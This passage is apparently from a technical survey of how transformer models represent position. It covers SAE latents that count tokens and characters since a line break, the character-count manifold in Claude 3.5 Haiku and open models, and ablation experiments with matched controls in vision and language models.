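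Natural text confounds this comparison in two ways. Only long sentences have a token 40 places after the last full stop, and many of them come from lists or legal documents, so a latent for legal language would seem to count tokens within a sentence. The first token after a full stop usually has a capital letter, so a latent for capitalised words peaks at distance 1. Comparing the same word at different distances controls for capitalisation but not for the type of document.

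A better solution for line breaks is to delete them all from ordinary prose and insert new ones at a fixed width. The distance from the last break then has almost nothing to do with the content. Starting each excerpt at a random place in its document does the same for the distance from the start of the input. No similar method works for sentences, because moving a full stop changes the text.

The counts also correlate with each other. In a paragraph of two ten-token sentences, a latent that counts perfectly from the start of the paragraph has a correlation of 0.50 with the distance from the start of the sentence, because the two distances are equal throughout the first sentence. With three such sentences the correlation is 0.33. To tell the two kinds of counter apart, one can compare tokens at the same distance from the last full stop but different distances from the paragraph break.

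The unit of the count also matters. Line wrapping depends on the number of characters since the last break, which rises with the number of tokens because a token averages about four characters. Lines made of unusually short or long words separate the two counts, since ten two-character tokens fill 20 characters and ten eight-character tokens fill 80.

### Two rules for ranking the latents

An SAE can have over 100,000 latents, so the investigator needs a score to sort them by. One option is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between a latent's strength and the distance from the start, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the two quantities. A latent that always rises with distance scores 1 and one that always falls scores −1, even if the relationship isn't linear.

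The other option is the variance of the latent's mean activation across distances. If $m_i(d)$ is the average strength of latent $i$ over all tokens at distance $d$, and $\bar m_i$ is the average of $m_i(d)$ over the $D$ distances, the score is

$$V_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\big(m_i(d) - \bar m_i\big)^2$$

This score is high whenever the profile $m_i(d)$ is uneven, regardless of its shape.

Four made-up latents over nine distances show how the rules differ:

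| Mean strength at distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | $\rho$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6.67 |
| Peak in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.22 |
| Peak near the start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | 4.22 |
| Rising weakly | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.07 |

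The latent with its peak in the middle fires only at distances 4 to 6, so it is clearly positional, but its rank correlation is exactly 0 because the rise before the peak cancels the fall after it. With its peak near the start, the same latent has a correlation of −0.54 and looks like one that falls steadily. Rank correlation therefore misses some of the latents that tile a range and misdescribes others. It would also miss a periodic latent. Bhalla and colleagues found such latents for calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B. Some respond to the last digit, so they activate every ten years, and others respond to the decade.

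The variance finds all the strong latents in the table but, like the position score for GPT-2, it is higher for latents that fire strongly, so the weakly rising latent ranks far below them. This can be a serious problem. Suppose a latent fires with strength 20 on verbs, and verbs make up 10% of the tokens in the first half of a line and 14% in the second. Its mean strength rises from 2 to 2.8, and $V$ is 0.16. A latent that fires with strength 0.5 on every token in one tenth of the line, and nowhere else, gets only 0.02. Even if verbs were equally common everywhere, sampling noise alone would give the verb latent a higher score, about 0.04 with 1,000 tokens per distance.

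Dividing $V_i$ by the latent's total variance over all tokens fixes this. The result is the share of the latent's variance that distance explains, which is 0.4% for the verb latent and 100% for the narrow one. Plotting the profile also helps, because noise makes it jagged and a real count usually makes it smooth.

### Counters in Gemma 2 2B

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used rank correlation to look for counters among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with rotary position embeddings. Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and many researchers had suspected they were training artefacts. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and had about 16,000 latents per layer.

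They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured each token's distance from the beginning of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They then correlated each distance with the projection of the residual stream onto a latent's decoder direction, and counted the latent as tracking that distance if $|\rho|$ exceeded 0.4. They used the projection rather than the latent's activation because they reasoned that the direction itself encodes position, whether or not the projection is large enough to activate the latent. Using the projection also avoids long runs of tied zeros, which carry no rank information.

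Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10 of 26, while those that track distance from the start of the input occur throughout the model. All three kinds have outliers that stand out from the other dense latents. In layer 5, for example, one latent responds at the beginning of each sentence, especially topic sentences, another responds at the beginning of each paragraph, and a third tracks position in the whole input.

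The features that track the start of the input help show how far into a text rotary models carry information about absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position hardly affects attention after index 25. A direction that only separated the first 25 tokens from the rest would reach a $|\rho|$ of at most 0.27 on texts of 1,024 tokens. A direction that switched once from one value to another would have to do so at index 58 or later to pass 0.4. Gemma's residual stream must therefore hold some information about absolute position beyond the opening tokens, although $\rho$ doesn't show how precise it is.

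Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one fires when the projection is positive and the other when it is negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. Both members of a pair get about the same $|\rho|$, so a count of trackers may include the same counter twice.

Sentence trackers and paragraph trackers are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues note that latents with a high correlation for full stops also have a high correlation for newlines, and they labelled a latent a sentence tracker if it passed both tests. A good paragraph counter can pass the sentence test, as the two-sentence paragraph above shows, so some of their sentence trackers may count from the paragraph break. They suggest that training does little to align an SAE's dense latents with the model's own directions, because any mixture of two directions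 that are always active reconstructs the stream equally well. A single latent could therefore blend a sentence counter and a paragraph counter.

When Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines into a paragraph purely as formatting, the paragraph tracker in layer 5 did not respond to them. It seems to track position in the actual paragraph, for which distance from the last newline is only a proxy. The full stop is likewise only a proxy for the end of a sentence, since abbreviations contain full stops and questions end without one.

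The search also leaves out latents that count within a narrow band of positions. A latent that fires on 50 neighbouring positions of a 1,024-token text is active on only 5% of tokens, so it doesn't count as dense, and rank correlation would probably miss it anyway. The results therefore don't show whether Gemma has narrow bands like those in GPT-2. The dense latents can't be an artefact of the dictionary alone, because when Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from another layer's activations and trained a new SAE, it developed hardly any dense latents.

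### Characters since the last line break

In the most detailed study of a counter, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. To break a line correctly, the model has to compute how many characters the line has so far, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. They deleted the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicts the breaks in the right places with high probability.

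Gurnee and colleagues defined a token's character count as the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the features show that the model does not store it along one straight direction.

Researchers studying Haiku used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers together. They averaged each feature's strength at every character count in a line and looked for smooth profiles with a large variance between counts. They found ten such features, each of which rises and falls over its own range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen towards the end of the line. At most counts two features are active, so their relative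 strengths indicate where in the overlap the token lies. GPT-2's positional latents cover the token index in a similar way, but Haiku has to compute the character count itself.

To see the shape underlying the features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Six components capture 95% of the variance. The averages trace a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the resulting curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. This shows that ten overlapping features can describe all 150 points. The GPT-2 bands have not yet been tested this way.

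The curve also ripples. The average vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to packing many vectors into few dimensions. If every count were similar only to its neighbours and orthogonal to all others, the 150 vectors would need many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the sharp peak between neighbours but adds ripples further out.

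Gurnee and colleagues found character-count features with very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that wider dictionaries do not keep splitting these ranges more finely. Some features did split, but along another variable. Of three features that cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, one activates more on long lines and another on tokens close to the end of the line.

### How the model computes the count and uses it

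Token embeddings encode each token's length in characters, and attention heads in the first layer add these lengths up. Each head treats the last newline as an attention sink, much as heads treat the first token of a text. It attends to the newline for the first few tokens of the line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so whether the newline still gets attention shows roughly how many tokens the line has so far.

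One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then switches to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters into the stream. After it switches, the current token must be at least twelve or so tokens into the line, and the estimate is about 48. The head then adjusts the estimate for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. One head gives only a crude estimate, but different heads switch at different distances, so combining them gives a better one. The outputs of five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The later heads refine the estimate from the earlier ones.

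The model stores the line width separately, on the newline tokens. To detect that a line is almost full, it has to compare the character count at the current token with the width at the last newline, and attention is well suited to this. If both numbers lay on the same circle, a head could rotate one of them by a fixed angle, much as a head could attend a fixed distance back along GPT-2's helix. The attention score would then peak when a certain number of characters remained, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the score would be proportional to the product of the count and the width, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. This is one advantage of representing counts on a curve.

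Gurnee and colleagues found several heads in Haiku that do this with different offsets. One head alone can be ambiguous. For example, one produces similar outputs at 5 and 17 remaining characters. The other heads' outputs change most in the ranges where this head's output changes less, and the sum of all their outputs spaces the remaining counts evenly along a curve in two dimensions. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary separates line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

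### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether Haiku uses the character count that its activations contain. They removed the count's subspace from the residual stream at one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly anywhere else. As a baseline, they removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share it. The researchers consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features.

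A finer experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. The prompt had lines of at most 50 characters, and the last line had reached 42 when the next word was due. The word was "aluminum.", which needs ten characters, so the model predicted a line break. For a range of other counts $c$, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count by the average for $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

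The intervention changed the character count in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts six characters apart for consistency. Changing the count only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar interventions on the number of remaining characters also changed the prediction.

The third test altered the text instead of the activations. Some of the heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in Git's output, where counting from the newline would be wrong. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings at the same places. Most lowered the probability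 of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted it were mostly code symbols or delimiters such as ">>" and "||", and strings that distracted the heads more tended to have a larger effect. These results support the account of the heads without relying on edits to the activations, though an unusual string may also affect the model in other ways.

### The same search in open models

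Haiku's weights are not public, so others cannot repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, ran the search on models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last break. They also computed how much of the variance of the average activations lies in the first three principal components. The table adds a rough typical error, which treats the counts as evenly spread over the line:

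| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Typical error (characters) | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

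In Haiku the signal was already strong after layer 1, but in all of these models the best layer comes after the first two. The scores also depend on the set-up. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.86 for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe fitted only to counts from 20 to 150.

The last column describes averages, not single tokens. Gemma-3-4B has the highest share, yet its probe is among the worst. Its averages lie on a low-dimensional curve, but its individual activations scatter widely around that curve or follow it in a way that a single direction cannot capture.

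Sinii and Balagansky also measured how the curve turns in its first two components. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 it completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. This match may arise because the analysis covers only counts up to 150. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the curve in Llama did not start a second turn in the three dimensions they examined.

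GPT-2 scores low in the table and also fails at the task. Its four sizes rank a newline as the most likely next token at only 12% to 20% of the places where one belongs, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m and 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than Pythia-410m, so the gap isn't due to size. Sinii and Balagansky attribute it to how much formatted text was in the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages, which seldom have lines of fixed width, while Pythia's training data included source code, emails and court opinions. A model that rarely sees wrapped lines gains little from counting the characters in a line, and GPT-2's position table doesn't supply this count. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training one model on both kinds of data. Size also matters among models that do learn the task, since Pythia-160m reaches only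 36%.

### Latents in open dictionaries and their labels

Sinii and Balagansky took public SAEs at the best layer of Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 and ranked the latents by the variance of their mean activation, because some latents are active only over a narrow range of counts. For example, the fourth-ranked latent in Llama peaks near 62 characters, and the fifth-ranked in Gemma-2 near 69. A rank correlation could easily have missed both, since their peaks are near the middle of the line. The peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line in all three models, but in GPT-2 the profiles are less clean and cluster at the ends.

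They then projected the average activations onto the span of the selected latents' directions. In Llama and Gemma-2, the projected curve nearly coincides with the original in the first five components, but in GPT-2 the gaps are larger. This is a weaker test than the reconstruction in Haiku, because a projection can combine the directions with any weights, including negative ones, whereas an SAE can only weight each direction by how strongly its latent activates.

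Public SAEs usually come with labels written by a language model after it reads texts on which a latent fires strongly. Sinii and Balagansky found that these labels often sound plausible but miss the latent's role in counting. The texts may be alike mainly in their distance from a line break, so the language model will probably name whatever topic or word type they happen to share.

Even accurate labels leave out the larger shape, as with GPT-2's bands. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, for example, one latent on Llama's temperature curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another concerns extreme heat.

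People do not do much better from examples alone. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features in Haiku that seemed vaguely about newlines, and could separate their roles only by testing them on synthetic text. Some responded to how many characters a line had left when it ended early, which helps predict the next word because a word short enough to fit would have been on that line. The researchers had begun the project with only probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they did not yet know that the character count and the line width were separate quantities, and features helped them find what to measure. They also found families of features for the row and column of Markdown tables by plotting activations over 20 synthetic tables.

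Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its count by measuring how many characters separate the model's first predicted line break from the correct one, with lines of up to 300 characters. Removing the top three principal components of the count averages at layer 5 raised this distance from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

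They also tried a subspace defined by three probes, one for the count and two for the sine and cosine of its angle on the helix. The probes predicted the count well, but removing their directions barely changed the error at the widths used to fit the probes. As with probes for the token index, the directions that predict the count well need not be the ones along which the activations change most with the count, so most of the curve can remain in the stream after removing the probe directions.

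A training experiment led to a similar result. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to move its activations towards an ideal helix in the probes' three coordinates, without training it on the line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied just those coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes elsewhere in the stream.

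## Testing whether the model uses the positional information found

To test whether a model uses the positional information in its activations, researchers change that information while the model runs and measure the effect on its output. This is fairly easy with line breaks, because predicting a line break depends directly on the character count. No single prediction depends so directly on the index from the start of a text, so an edit may have small effects spread over many tokens. Any edit to an activation also does some damage unrelated to position, and without good controls the effects of that damage look like the effects of changing the positional information.

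The most thorough example comes from image models. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues worked through the whole procedure in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*.

### Editing a set of latents

An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Given a set $P$ of positional latents, the edit replaces their strengths $f_i$ by new ones $f_i'$, and the model continues from

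$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in P} (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

There are three common choices for $f_i'$. Zeroing sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the latent's average over all tokens, which removes the variation with position but keeps the latent's typical contribution. Swapping takes the strengths from another token. For example, the token at index 20 might get those of the token at index 100. Zeroing is the crudest, because some positional latent is normally always active and the model has never processed a vector without one. Swapping uses only strengths that really occur, although their combination with the rest of the vector may be new.

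The formula above keeps the error $\varepsilon$, so with no edit it returns exactly $x$. Many studies instead replace $x$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which drops $\varepsilon$. This changes the output even without any edit, so a fair baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction. Since $\varepsilon$ may also contain positional information, it is worth running the test both with and without it.

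The latents to remove should be chosen by when they fire, not by how their removal affects the output. Otherwise the test is circular, because removing some latents damages the output more than removing others, whether or not they carry position.

### Twenty latents in an image model

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of patches and processes each patch as a token. The models in this study use 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Four of the models add a learned position vector to each patch at the input, as GPT-2 does for tokens. Mannes and colleagues trained an SAE with 3,840 latents on each of these models, after the second of its twelve blocks.

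To find positional latents, the researchers divided each latent's mean activation in its most active row by its mean activation over the whole 14-by-14 grid, and did the same for columns. A latent that fires equally everywhere scores 1, one that fires equally on only two rows scores 7, and one that fires on a single row scores 14. For each of the 196 positions, they kept the latent with the highest row score and the one with the highest column score. Many positions shared a latent, so only 18 to 24 latents remained in each model. The main model had 20, and 18 of them each covered one or two neighbouring rows or columns, together tiling the grid. When the researchers shuffled an image's patches, the latents still fired on the same rows or columns.

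They then zeroed these latents and trained a probe to predict each patch's exact position. They trained it on shuffled images so that it couldn't infer position from content (sky is usually at the top). Chance accuracy is 0.5%.

| Positional latents zeroed | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 99.7% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 22.9% |

The probe's 99.7% accuracy is for the unedited reconstruction. Zeroing 20 random latents lowered it only to 99.1%, but this is a poor control because the median latent fires on less than 0.5% of tokens, while the positional latents fire on 14% to 31%. Mannes and colleagues therefore drew five more sets that matched the positional latents in how often and how strongly they fire. Zeroing these also left position readable, but it lowered the model's image classification accuracy by 2 to 5 points more than the unedited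 reconstruction did. Zeroing the positional latents must therefore cause a larger loss to be evidence that the model uses position.

Ablation tests in language models also need matched controls. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected latents cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating other sets matched for size, firing frequency and average strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

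In a rerun with 1,000 images, zeroing the twenty latents left the probe at 16.6%, but adding the SAE's error back raised it to 67.2%. Across the four models, the probe recovered to between 57% and 93%. Much of the position information that a linear probe can read is therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE misses, and the 22.9% figure overstates how completely the twenty latents hold position.

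### What the model does with them

With the error added back, only the chosen latents change. The table gives the percentage of images that three of the models classify correctly after each edit (the fourth has no classifier):

| Edit | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Matched random latents zeroed | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Positional latents zeroed | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
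| Positional latents set to their mean | 62.8 | 59.8 | 65.1 |
| Swapped with the same patch of another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Swapped between patches of one image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |

Zeroing the positional latents lowers performance by 14 to 19 points more than zeroing matched latents. Replacing their activation strengths with strengths from real images gives better evidence, because two such swaps can differ only in whether the strengths come from the right position. Taking the strengths from the same patch of another image lowers performance by at most 0.7 points, so the latents contain hardly any information about the image itself. Taking them from other patches of the same image lowers performance by 24 to 31 points more than the first swap does. On one image, this second swap changed the model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug without any change to the pixels.

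The error still holds the true position, so the model receives two contradictory positions after the swap, and part of that loss may come from the contradiction. Even so, the contradiction could matter only if the model reads the latents.

The edits were also specific. Zeroing only the row latents lowered the row probe's $R^2$ from 0.99 to 0.52 in the main model, while the column probe's stayed above 0.92 in all four models. Zeroing the column latents lowered the column probe's $R^2$ and largely spared the row probe's. This comparison shows that an edit removes one property and spares a closely related one, which zeroing random latents can't show. In text, a similar test could check whether removing a token's index from the start leaves its count from the last line break intact.

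Tests should measure the model's output as well as the probe's accuracy, because one can fall while the other stays high. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the position vectors among the patches, so that each place still had a fixed vector but neighbours no longer had similar ones, a probe still named every place correctly. The main model's classification accuracy fell from 81.2% to 28.5%. To detect this kind of change, they also computed a grid score, which measures how strongly the similarity of two patches' vectors depends on their closeness on the grid. The score is 1 if nearer patches are always more alike and 0 if distance makes no difference. It was 0.76 in the intact model and 0.01 after the shuffle. It also stayed low, at 0.25, when adding the reconstruction error back restored the probe's accuracy, which suggests that the latents hold the arrangement of the grid while the error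 holds scattered cues to individual places.

### Rotary image models rebuild position

The same method failed on the rotary image models. In one of them, reconstructing the activations with the SAE raised the grid score by up to 0.21, compared with about 0.06 in the models with position vectors. When reconstruction alone changes the score this much, there is little point in interpreting the effect of an edit. In another, zeroing 22 latents lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.86. No latent had a row or column score above 3.4, while the positional latents in the other models averaged between 5 and 10.

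Mannes and colleagues edited the rotations instead. Each head in these models rotates half of its dimension pairs by an angle that depends on the patch's row and the other half by an angle that depends on its column. Setting a rotation angle to zero removes that positional signal exactly, without a reconstruction step. With all row rotations off, the row probe's accuracy in one model fell from 65.5% to 7.8% (chance is 7.1%), while the column probe's stayed at about 63%.

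With all rotations switched off in the first six blocks and left on in the last six, the later blocks restored 50% to 71% of the grid score. The models with position vectors recovered nothing. In one of them, the probe's accuracy at the last block fell from 91% to 12% when the positional latents were removed. These models receive position once, at the input, while a rotary model applies it again in every block.

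A model's ability to rebuild positional information can hide the importance of a component. Mannes and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of the lost grid score each one restores. With the early rotations already off, removing the top head's rotations lowered one model's classification accuracy by 4.3 points, more than removing any other head's. In the unmodified model, the same removal lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, about as much as for several other heads, so ablating one head at a time there would not have singled it out.

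The study also includes a model with both position vectors and rotations. Turning off the rotations cut its classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a probe's accuracy at reading exact position rose slightly, from 85.1% to 88.6%.

### From images to text

The edits and controls should transfer well to GPT-2 with a few changes, since GPT-2 has learned position vectors and its fifty bands look much like the rows and columns of the image models.

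A language model makes a prediction at every token, so one can measure the rise in loss separately at each index. Swaps need more care. A latent at index 100 may respond slightly to content as well as position, so copying its strength to index 20 of the same text could leak information about later words, which the causal mask normally hides. The strengths should instead come from index 100 of a different text, and the control should use those from index 20 of that text. The distance between the swapped indices also matters. GPT-2 was barely affected when ten neighbouring tokens shared one position vector, so exchanging the latents of indices 40 and 45 would probably have no effect even if the model relies on them heavily.

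The average also depends on which tokens it includes. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) ablated 2,700 latents one at a time at the tokens where each fires most strongly. About two thirds of the variance in the effects came from differences between tokens for the same latent. The effects did not clearly grow or shrink towards the end of the text (the correlation was −0.09), so there is no simple correction for position. The paper recommends reporting the number and location of the sampled positions. It also warns against comparing ablation effects between SAEs of different sparsity. If one SAE uses half as many latents to rebuild the same activation, each latent accounts for more of that activation, so ablating one has a larger effect.

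The results for rotary models transfer less well to language models. Rotary image models get absolute position mainly from the edge of the image, whereas rotary language models get it from the causal mask. SAEs do find latents that track absolute position in these language models, such as the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off a language model's rotations wouldn't remove absolute position, because the causal mask would still supply it. It would remove information about the distances between words, and in the models of Ruscio and colleagues, this made attention depend more on absolute position.

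Language models probably rebuild positional information too, because every causal layer can derive position anew. An edit at one layer of a rotary language model may therefore fade within a few layers, so the investigator should either repeat it at every layer or use a probe to check how many layers it lasts.

### Removing one direction in Llama

Ruscio and colleagues did try to remove absolute position from a rotary language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their measure is again the rise in $R^2$ from adding the two absolute indices, averaged over all heads. They fitted a probe for position at one layer and projected out its direction $w$ there:

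$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In a separate experiment they zeroed the 52 heads, a tenth of the total, that attend most strongly to the first token.

| Edit | Mean rise in $R^2$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0111 | |
| Best position direction removed at one layer | 0.0107 | 3% |
| 52 heads that read the first token zeroed | 0.0102 | 8% |
| 52 random heads zeroed | 0.0092 | 17% |

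The random heads made about twice as much difference as the heads the theory points to. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that part of the position dependence arises in the softmax of every head and the rest is spread over many directions of the residual stream.

Removing this direction could not have had a large effect, because the paper roughly estimates that the residual stream supplies only 18% of the position dependence in this small model. Removing all positional information from the stream would have lowered the measure by 18%, and removing the single direction achieved about a sixth of that. The edit also acted at only one layer, so it did not affect earlier attention heads, and later layers could rebuild the positional information.

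The comparison of heads is harder to interpret. The measure is a share of the variance in attention, so it can fall because position matters less or because something else varies more. Zeroing 52 heads also disturbs everything downstream. Ruscio and colleagues don't report how much the 17% varies between random sets. They also didn't compare the probe's direction with a random one, and they measured attention rather than the model's predictions. The experiment provides little evidence about whether Llama uses absolute position to predict text.

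Removing the direction that best predicts a property doesn't necessarily remove the property. If one coordinate of the stream holds the index exactly and another holds the index plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, the best probe reads only the first. After that coordinate is projected out, a new probe on the second still locates a token to within about 10 places. Real position means are spread over more dimensions, about 11 in GPT-2. In the image model, zeroing 4 of the 20 latents left the probe at 95.9%, and in Llama, removing three probe directions for the character count barely affected line breaks.

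Language models have this kind of redundancy for other properties too. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ablating a GPT-2 latent for a name lowered the model's preference for that name when it was the right answer, so each latent contributed. But ablating fifteen such latents together still left the model right on 98% of prompts. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted latents that each fire on a single word or word fragment. In one family of SAEs for Llama, the affected token returned to near its original rank among the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time. The latents mattered more in two other families, so the result depends on the SAE as well as the model. So an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

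Removing the whole positional component has much larger effects. Dong and colleagues subtracted the position means from the queries and keys of their rotary TinyLlama. In the fifth-layer head they plotted, the scores between the first few tokens and the rest dropped sharply, and the usual decline of scores with distance flattened. They also made the opposite edit to the values of the first four tokens, keeping only the average vector for each position. This raised perplexity only from 6.1 to 6.6, so most of what later tokens get from these four is the same in every text.

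Their most constructive test used a TinyLlama without position encodings, which breaks down on texts longer than those it was trained on. They stretched its position means to cover the greater length and replaced the originals with the stretched versions in certain layers. The model could then process longer texts without further training, about as well as with existing methods. This improvement shows that the model uses these vectors.

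### Position bias and single coordinates

Many language models use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* that information about absolute position in the residual stream causes part of this bias. The channel in the title is one coordinate of the stream.

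Their test task gives the model a list of random keys and values and asks for the value of one key. In Mistral-7B, they blocked the tokens of the right pair from attending to any earlier token except the first, but only in layers 2 to 8. Attention to that pair then rose in the unedited layers 15 to 20, wherever the pair stood in the list, and accuracy rose too. Attention to a pair in the middle nearly matched attention to one at the beginning. They attribute this to position, since tokens that can't attend to earlier ones look like tokens from the start of the text. However, the edit also keeps the content of the earlier pairs out of these tokens, which could make the right pair easier to find.

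To find coordinates that track position, Yu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and fitted a smooth curve to each coordinate. They kept coordinates that rose or fell steadily in more than a quarter of the layers, took the ten smoothest, and chose the one that gave the lowest loss on 100 retrieval prompts when scaled. In Mistral, subtracting 0.3 from the chosen coordinate at the tokens of one pair raised attention to that pair above attention to the first pair, even when the question asked for a different pair. The intervention changed attention directly, but they did not compare it with the same change in another coordinate.

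The method they propose multiplies the coordinate by a constant, in the middle layers and only when the last token computes its attention. In five of the eight models the constant was 0, so the method simply deletes the coordinate there. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over different places for the relevant information. The second task is to answer a question from one relevant document among 20:

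| Model | Retrieval, before | After | Documents, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55.6 | 63.8 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.0 | 53.9 | 44.1 | 49.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.2 | 73.1 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2 | 94.2 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.3 | 97.5 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 79.6 | 92.5 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| MPT-30B | 50.7 | 65.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 |

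The gains on documents are better evidence than those on retrieval, because the search had tuned the coordinate on retrieval. They are smaller but occur in all eight models. If the coordinate carries a bias towards the start, deleting it should help with late information and perhaps hurt with early information. Qwen fits this well, with retrieval accuracy rising from 56% to 94% for the last pair and falling from 100% to 97% for the first. MPT did the opposite, gaining 28 points at the start and losing 5 at the end. LLaMA-2-13B lost 33 points at the start without gaining anywhere. In Vicuna-7B, multiplying the coordinate by more than 1 moved attention towards the start of the prompt, and multiplying it by a negative number moved it towards the end. This graded response is hard to explain as general damage to the model.

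It is less certain that the coordinate works because it tracks position. When Yu and colleagues dropped the requirement that it rise or fall steadily, four of the five models they checked reached exactly the same accuracy. When they dropped the tuning step and kept the requirements about position, LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma did slightly worse than with no edit. Tracking position was thus neither needed to find a helpful coordinate nor enough to identify one. Comparing the coordinate with others of similar size that don't vary with position would help settle this. The edit had small side effects on a test of general knowledge, changing scores by at most 0.6 points, but that test uses short prompts, in which position bias hardly matters.

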